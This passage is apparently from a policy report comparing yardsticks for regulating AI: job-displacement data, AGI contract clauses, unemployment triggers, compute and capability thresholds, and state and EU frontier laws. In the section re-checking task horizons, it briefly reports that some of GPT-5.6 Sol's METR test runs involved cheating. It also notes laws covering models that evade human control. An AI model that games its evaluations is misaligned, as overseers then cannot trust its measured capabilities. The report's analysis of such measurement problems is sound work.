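Most workers worry about displacement, which is the hardest of the three to count. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) cites 54,694 American job losses in 2025 for which AI was named as a factor, about 5 percent of the more than 1.1 million announced cuts. But employers choose which factors to name. Some may prefer to blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, and others would have a reason to stop mentioning AI if they were taxed for it.

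A count of layoffs also leaves out people companies never hired. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for economic policy points to evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI also creates some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

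Several bills would improve the data. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) describes a bipartisan proposal to require major companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their layoffs and hiring. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a later bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would track layoffs in which AI is "a substantial factor". Tracking these layoffs would still require someone to decide what counts as substantial.

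### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For several years, a large commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on economic share. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". It refers to work that AI could do, and it leaves unclear whether "most" means tasks, hours or wages. That vagueness does little harm in a mission statement, but it mattered in the contract because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

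Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the attempts to make the definition workable. A 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information uncovered, replaced the share of work with a sum of money. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this test still required a forecast, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn rather than on profits already made, which accountants can count. A company could also earn that much from one very popular product that did only a small part of the world's work.

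In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but had to stay within a compute limit if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration. The companies could check compliance with that limit while a system was still in training, long before a panel could judge the system's effect on work.

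The companies confirmed this arrangement in February 2026 and replaced it in April. Microsoft's license now lasts through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause no longer has any effect. If so, OpenAI's president could say in September, without affecting Microsoft's rights, that the company had achieved AGI. Both companies now know when their obligations end, which they could not have known from a definition of AGI.

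### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a measure based on profits as a share of the world economy. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise would take effect when a company's profits reached a set fraction of world output, and the company would give away a larger share at higher levels. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a cutoff of 1 percent would require annual profits of over $1.1 trillion, whereas the AGI clause's $100 billion was a total over many years.

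Companies give up little by making the promise while none of them is near the cutoff, which is the main reason to ask for it early. Companies also publish audited profits, so outsiders could check whether one had passed the cutoff, though a company with subsidiaries in many countries can make its profits look smaller.

Profits may also arrive long after the harm. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat quoted by Common Dreams, argued for a tax on AI use on the grounds that it would work "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit". Competition could also keep AI prices low, so that most of the gains went to the companies that use it. No developer would then reach the cutoff, however many people had lost their jobs.

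### Support that starts when unemployment rises

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler measure, the unemployment rate. A 1970 program already extends unemployment benefits when a state's rate is high. According to Anthropic's framework, the program's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would rewrite those triggers.

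Newer proposals respond specifically to AI. Casar's bill, dated August 6, would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent. Senator Brian Schatz's plan calls for a government-wide response after two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 percent (Axios, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). A bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would allow 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, rather than the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

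Anthropic's framework has three tiers: unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. The table shows when each proposal would take effect if unemployment started at 4.5 percent and rose by a quarter of a point every month.

| Proposal | Cutoff for unemployment | What follows | Takes effect after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | Above 5% | Higher tax on AI companies, more money for public jobs | 2 months |
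| Schatz's plan | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Government-wide response | 10 months |
| Wyden's bill | 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | 16 months |
| Anthropic's second tier | About 10% | More income support and retraining, rules on the pace of displacement | 22 months |

The last row includes a duty for companies that use AI. If disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, applied equally to all firms. It is harder to say when the third tier would take effect, because "historical peaks" could mean the US unemployment rate of nearly 15 percent in April 2020, which this scenario would reach after about three and a half years, or the roughly 25 percent of 1933, which would take almost seven.

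The proposals also introduce taxes at different stages. Casar's tax starts at once. Anthropic lists levies on AI use only as candidates for its third tier and does not yet advocate any, though Osmonbekov reports that its chief executive has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use. AI companies would pay these taxes, so they would benefit from a late trigger.

Other proposals don't specify a cutoff. The plan quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) would begin payments "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes automatic support, but an online critique by ylhtools-web, in *Policy Analysis*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify who would define the displacement measures that trigger that support.

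None of the numerical cutoffs measures AI, so an ordinary recession would trigger them too. That makes sense for benefits, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause. It makes less sense for a tax on AI companies, which would rise in a recession that AI had nothing to do with. The unemployment rate also misses people who stop looking for work or keep their jobs at lower pay, so Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of national income as well.

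### Too late for dangerous capabilities

Economic share would be a poor trigger for safeguards against misuse or loss of control, because use and displacement change only after deployment, often long after. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval partly to get earlier evidence. A model that a company keeps for its own use, such as Claude Mythos 5, may do no paid work outside the company.

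A cutoff based on economic share would miss some of the most dangerous skills because they have almost no legal market. For example, a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would add nothing to AI's share of wages. A model that answered most of the world's customer-service calls would add a great deal to that share, so the cutoff would flag it even though it might need no protection against misuse.

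### The case for using it in labor and tax policy

The same features are much less of a problem when the harm is job loss. Unemployment figures let a government estimate fairly directly how many people need help with their rent, which it can't do from knowing that a training run used 10²⁶ operations. A late trigger is also easier to accept, because the government can replace lost wages after a layoff but can't undo an attack.

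An automatic trigger also lets lawmakers act without first agreeing on a forecast. In the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the AI tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job loss are wrong, and that the money will be there if they are right. Her first point is only partly true, since AI companies could sell a great deal without causing unemployment and would still pay the basic rate. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* likewise favors labor policies that grow with AI's effects, because overreacting wastes resources and underpreparing leaves workers without support.

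Some policies, however, need to start before a trigger is reached. Anthropic wants to give Americans investment accounts while unemployment is still normal, because the accounts need years to grow. Benefit systems also need early attention. During the pandemic, many states' outdated computers couldn't handle the number of claims, and those states took months to put emergency extensions into effect. If that happened again, Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits could be triggered automatically at 8.5 percent unemployment and still reach people months late.

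## The same systems under each yardstick: where the measures agree and disagree

The table applies six cutoffs to seven models to show how far the yardsticks agree on which models to flag. If they agreed completely, a regulator could use whichever was easiest to apply. The index cutoff is a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The developer's threshold is the one its safety policy sets for automated or accelerated AI research. The cutoff for economic share is completing 10 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard that a client would accept. The last row shows a hypothetical small open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

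| Model | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8-hour horizon at 50% | ECI of 160 | Developer's own threshold | 10% of freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above (estimated) | Unknown | Above (measured) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Above (estimated) | Above (estimated) | Above (measured) | Above (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Above (estimated) |
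| GPT-5.6 Sol | Above (estimated) | Unknown | Above (measured) | Above (measured) | Below (estimated) | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Above (estimated) | Above (estimated) | Above (estimated) | Above (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Unknown |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Near the line (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Above (estimated) | Near the line (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Muse Wonder | Above (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
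| Small distilled model | Below alone, above with its teacher (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) | Below (estimated) |

An entry is "measured" if someone tested that model on that yardstick, and "estimated" if it relies on a related model, a trend or a company's own judgment. Only 4 of the 42 entries are measured and 11 are unknown, so much of any comparison between yardsticks is guesswork.

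### Where the estimates come from

All the compute entries are estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts its successor, Opus 4.6, above the EU's cutoff, but it could be on either side of the old American cutoff of 10²⁶. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has speculated that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok-3, they reached about 7 × 10²⁷ by October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon would be above the old American cutoff even if it used only a fiftieth of that.

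It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the EU's cutoff. Training its ancestor Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025. If Moonshot's training compute grew fivefold each year, the new model would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the cutoff, but if it only doubled each year, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁴, below the cutoff.

On the index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and the best models have gained about 14 points a year, so a leading model from February 2026, such as Opus 4.6, would be near 157. The entry for Mythos Preview is based on Fable 5, a close relative. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's first public model of the Mythos class and gives it 161. Applying the same growth rate to Gemini 3 Pro's 153 gives about 166 for Gemini 4 Argon. Open models have trailed the best closed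 ones by about four months, which would put Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Fable 5, or a little lower if Kimi's developer trains more heavily on test-like tasks.

The economic column also relies on results from related models. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8.3 percent of the freelance projects, so the older Opus 4.6 probably finishes fewer. Fable 5 finished about 16 percent, though with three times the budget per project.

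Google's entry for AI research is the least certain estimate in its column. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that the lab's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

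### Models that only some measures catch

Claude Opus 4.6 is above the 8-hour horizon but probably below the index cutoff (an ECI of 160), the freelance cutoff and Anthropic's own threshold. Part of this disagreement comes from where the cutoffs are set. On the frontier trend, systems reach an ECI of 160 two to three months after Opus 4.6. By then, task horizons that double every 3.6 months would have grown from 12 hours to about 20. A 20-hour cutoff would therefore have taken effect at about the same time as the ECI cutoff, and Opus 4.6 would probably have been below both.

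The measures would still disagree about the small distilled model if the cutoffs moved. Only compute can put the model over the threshold, and only if the rule counts the teacher's training, which brings the total to nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Every test of what the model can do would place it far below the cutoff, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

Conversely, an 80 percent pass mark on a hacking test would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, but training the model may have taken little more compute than the EU's cutoff, or less. If the EU raised that cutoff to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues advise, the model would probably not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

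None of the models in the table is known to have crossed its developer's own threshold, which makes that column the strictest. Whether a threshold is crossed can also depend on the developer as well as the model. The pace of progress across the whole company can meet Anthropic's present threshold, and METR estimates that this pace had about doubled by October. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold because one developer has more chips, more staff or better ways of using AI in its research.

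### How closely the measures move together

ECI and task horizon have moved together fairly closely. One doubling of METR's task horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index launched, and to about 4 at the later rates of progress. In a study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI compares both with two other capability measures, using the logarithm of the task horizon because it rises roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, so the measures may agree partly because they test similar skills.

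Time also inflates the correlation, because any two quantities that rise every year will be correlated, even if they are otherwise barely related. A policy usually has to compare models from the same few months, and the correlation is weaker among those. METR measured time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out at the same time. An attempt to predict those horizons from benchmark scores at first put Opus well ahead. After scores for a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks, the same method put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead.

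Two models with similar index scores can also differ widely in one skill. Leodex puts Fable 5 only 2 ECI points above GPT-5.5 Pro, or less than two months of frontier progress. But Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6 percent. A rule about automated programming that used only this test would treat the two models very differently.

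Even two measures of task length may disagree. Time horizons based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, were nearly four times as long as METR's in early 2026, though both grew at a similar pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* cites different human baselines as one reason. METR timed real professionals and let some of them use AI on research tasks, while the WeirdML figures assume a typical AI researcher working without it. Language models estimated the WeirdML times, and there are no real timings to check them against. An 8-hour cutoff would take effect about two doublings earlier on the WeirdML scale than on METR's.

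*How to game the METR plot* questions how much a smooth trend in horizons proves. When it was written, only 14 of METR's tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's horizon. The post also argues that METR's assumed curve makes almost any new success look like a continuation of the exponential trend. That would help explain why the trend looks so regular when the individual measurements are so uncertain.

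Compute correlates with capability among models built by similar methods at about the same time, but the correlation fails across generations, as it did for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a stronger model than Llama 3.1 405B, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the operations. A plot of compute against ECI for all models since 2022 would show both rising together, but it would be a poor guide to which of two models from different years is more capable.

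Conversions between these measures need care because benchmark scores don't show how far apart two models are, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Two measures may rank every model in the same order while one shows a small gap between two models and the other shows a large one. This matters a great deal for a claim that one measure exceeds another by a factor of 33.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

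Benchmark results agree more closely with one another than with performance on real work. Hong reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that did worse than an employee on Epoch AI's own tasks.

OpenAI has more detailed figures because its researchers give coding agents real tasks all day. It published them on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October finished without human intervention 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

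To convert these figures into task horizons with METR's formula, we treat each band as a single task length at its middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the curve through both points.

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

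The 50 percent figure for October is about the same as METR's first measurement for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The 50 percent figures grew slightly more slowly than METR's horizons. The 80 percent figures hardly grew, but they are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to 15-minute tasks, while the shortest tasks in the data take two hours.

Whether agents succeed depends at least as much on the type of work as on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25 percent of those writing code to run and serve models. A single time horizon for "AI research" would average these two kinds of work together.

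OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's first report of this kind, used an AI system to classify task outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Between roughly February and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so the result depends heavily on whether an intervention counts as failure. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, or because giving a hint is quicker than letting it search for an hour.

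That distinction also explains an apparent conflict in OpenAI's statements. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The announcement and the later result can both be true because the intern works under human direction.

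Agents that often fail can still be valuable. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because of a move to more expensive models. These numbers would count heavily toward a policy trigger based on how much companies use or value AI, but not toward one based on how often agents succeed without help.

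### Naam's comparison

Naam argues from OpenAI's data and similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Naam converts the ECI scores of the models in each company's data into task horizons, using the past relationship between ECI and METR's results, and compares these with the horizons on the companies' own work. At 80 percent success, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

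Naam also starts from the best ECI score that any company had reached on September 1. That score converts to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes calculated above, and 9 minutes for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, they correspond to converted horizons of 6 to 7 hours.

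Other data from Google support the idea of a gap between how much code AI writes and how much of the work it does alone. Decrypt reports that AI writes most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI made the other 12 percent or so on its own.

Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of tasks that a computer can score. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

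### How the argument holds up against the replies

The easiest objection is that researchers choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people hand over harder tasks, so the success rate can stay flat even though the agents are getting better. OpenAI warns that its comparison doesn't isolate changes in capability. If 80 percent of the tasks were watching training runs and 20 percent were writing serving code, OpenAI's success rates of 79 and 25 percent would give an overall rate of 68 percent. With an even split, the overall rate would drop to 52 percent even though no agent had changed.

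This weakens Naam's claim about slow growth more than the claim about a gap. Delegation could also make the agents look more capable than they are, since researchers have little reason to hand over work they expect an agent to get wrong. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' work.

Some real tasks are also impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in someone else's system, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. Failing such a task counts against the agent, even though no human could do it either. This matters most when the horizon is measured at a high success rate. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on only 80 percent, and an 80 percent horizon would be meaningless.

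The next table repeats the earlier calculation for October, assuming a fixed share of the tasks in each band was impossible. It compares the result with a converted horizon of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes).

| Share of tasks that nobody could finish | 80 percent horizon on the rest | Converted horizon is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 20 percent | 44 minutes | 9 |
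| 30 percent | 77 minutes | 5 |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it. They cast more doubt on the claim about growth. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, but if it was a fifth in March as well, the 80 percent horizon rose from 19 minutes to 44 minutes and doubled about every six months instead of every 19 months.

The conversion from index to horizon is the weakest step. The uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score alone spans almost 6 points, which corresponds to more than one doubling of the horizon. The conversion could also overstate how fast horizons grow at the top if it relies partly on older models, because their horizons rose through the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler considered could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

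METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol directly, which allows a check that doesn't rely on the index. If that model's success falls with task length as it does for Opus 4.6, its 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. Counting cheating as failure gives a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours and so an 80 percent horizon of about 1.1 hours, which is 5 or 6 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours and about 7 hours, or 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's ratio of 33 is therefore plausible if those runs are excluded, but about six times too large if cheating counts as failure.

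Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the larger ratios of 133 and 177, which are based on the best model from any company. It would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with its own models. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data on delegated tasks.

The hours also mean different things. METR times people who are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task in its two-hour band could be a four-hour task for METR, which alone would halve the gap.

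After all these corrections, agents still do noticeably worse on delegated research than on METR's tasks, though a gap of about 5 times is easier to defend than one of 33. But the charts are wrong only if read as forecasts of unaided office work. In January, METR (2026) had cautioned against reading too much into its time horizons, and Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people have often misread the chart because its measures are complicated.

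### Noise or a real difference

More testing would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon above 8 hours. At the recent pace, models take about 13 months to progress from the lower end to the upper end of the 95 percent interval that Cotra gives for it. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, is almost as wide. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is also too close to an ECI of 160, given the noise, to tell which side it is on. A policy can require another test in such cases, or specify in advance which end of the interval counts.

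Disputes about compute come mostly from missing information. Moonshot knows how many operations training Kimi K3.1 Pro took, and a disclosure rule would settle whether the total exceeds 10²⁵.

More testing wouldn't make compute and capability agree about the small distilled model, because compute describes how developers built it, not what it can do. It also wouldn't resolve the disagreement over Opus 4.6, which can finish many tasks that take a person a working day but, in Anthropic's judgment, can't replace a junior researcher. A junior researcher also has to notice which task to do next. If a regulator averaged the two measures to remove such a disagreement, the result would measure neither property.

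The gap between benchmarks and real work exists because delegated tasks are messier and because people step in, but its measured size also depends on noisy conversions, a changing mix of tasks and an unknown share of impossible tasks. Companies could reduce this uncertainty at modest cost by keeping a fixed sample of real delegated tasks, having skilled people attempt the ones that agents fail, and running every new model on the same sample. OpenAI's present figures don't hold the tasks constant as the agents change.

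## How laws have dealt with the mismatch between compute and capability

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this mismatch by using two measures in turn. Training compute, often combined with company revenue, determines which developers a law covers. Capability thresholds that each developer sets for itself then determine what it must do about a particular model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all the rules call for developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The rules differ much more on which models to cover.

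### The two stages in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

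A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and tests models against them. The law defines the harm as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least $1 billion in damage. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human intervention, or by evading human control. The company decides which test results show that a model could do any of these things.

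Under this arrangement, developers can tell before training starts whether the law applies, since they can estimate their compute and look up their revenue. It also allows separate thresholds for biology and hacking, which companies can revise without a new law as tests saturate.

But companies still have a lot of discretion. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any specific test. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little and in vague terms.

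SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention faster AI research, so the law doesn't clearly require companies to set a threshold for it, as Anthropic does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address. It describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is less developed so far. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two AI auditing bills in September, but the state has until January 2029 to set up its registry of auditors.

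The second stage can't correct mistakes in the first. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, but training it probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53's duties for frontier models would not apply to it, however dangerous its capabilities were.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as well as some expensive fine-tuned models. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to reach $100 million. If those prices had halved, the effective cutoff would have doubled to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ without any change in the law.

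In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous or more so. As Xinhua recounts, he also objected that the bill set strict standards without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which meant it could restrict systems that posed little risk.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute cutoff but applies most duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. The main change was in the duties themselves. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens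 its developer much less. It does nothing about small, dangerous models, although Newsom had cited them as a reason for the veto.

### How SB 53 narrowed during 2025

The early July 2025 version of SB 53 regulated companies more than individual models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer had to publish a report on each new general-purpose model it released, whatever the model's size. If its safety protocol did not cover a model, the developer had to explain why.

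The committee's amendments added the second stage. They required developers to disclose their capability thresholds, report when a model exceeded them and document their response. The amendments also exempted companies with under $100 million in annual revenue, to protect start-ups, and required independent audits from 2030. The committee drew several of these changes from the report by Bommasani and colleagues that Newsom had commissioned after his veto.

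Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to win over opponents. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers removed the audits, raised the revenue test to $500 million, excluded models below the compute cutoff, and took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

Excluding smaller models probably weakened the law most. Under the July version, OpenAI would have had to report on GPT-5 if it had started training a larger model. The final law covers only models that cross the cutoff themselves. A large frontier developer can therefore release a highly capable model that falls outside the rules for frontier models.

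Removing the attorney general's power to update the definition made the cutoff slower to change. Any update would have had to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covered them, how simple the test was and whether outsiders could check it. The first two considerations favor compute, and the third favors disclosure rules that make compute easier to verify. Even with that power, the attorney general could not have added poorer or less advanced developers without a new law, so there would have been no quick way to cover a dangerous model from a small company.

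California's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year and advises the legislature, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more developers as computing improves. Before the bill passed, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that better algorithms and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. If the legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027 and the change took effect in January 2028, the largest training runs could by then be five times larger.

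Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the law covers, because few companies publish their compute totals. In May 2026, CSIS counted only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶, but Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 would put it below the cutoff.

### New York drops its distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through similar changes. An earlier version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of compute to train, as well as distilled models that took at least $5 million of compute. CSIS believes lawmakers added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, the inexpensive Chinese model released in January 2025.

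At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered distilled models trained with far less compute than the main cutoff. It would have missed the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model trained on Llama's output, because generating that model's data and training it would cost only about $600,000. CSIS also argues that a rule about distillation wouldn't cover small, powerful models made in other ways. That is a good reason to write a broader rule, but New York removed the clause without replacing it.

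Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that adopted California's compute and revenue tests, but some differences remain. Gluck notes that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts universities doing academic research. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's regulator can also write rules to implement the law.

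Because California and New York share a definition, companies only have to work out their status once, but both states miss the same models. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law does more about the second stage because it requires outside evaluations that the other two states left optional.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

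The EU's AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability. A model falls into the Act's strictest category for general-purpose models if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

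A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that its model will meet it. It can then argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. Meta might make that argument for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, because DeepSeek built a stronger model with less than a tenth as many.

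The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider three kinds of evidence:

- The first is how the developer built the model, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output it handles.
- The second is what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.
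- The third is how widely people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of individual users also counts.

The Commission could designate Kimi K3.1 Pro even if its training compute turned out to be just under 10²⁵ FLOP, because the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test. But someone has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it. Moonshot published the weights within weeks of releasing the model, and a later designation could impose duties on Moonshot but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

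The Commission can change the compute cutoff or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This should be faster than passing a new law, which California would have to do. The cutoff was still 10²⁵ in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), although Erben and colleagues had advised raising it to 10²⁶.

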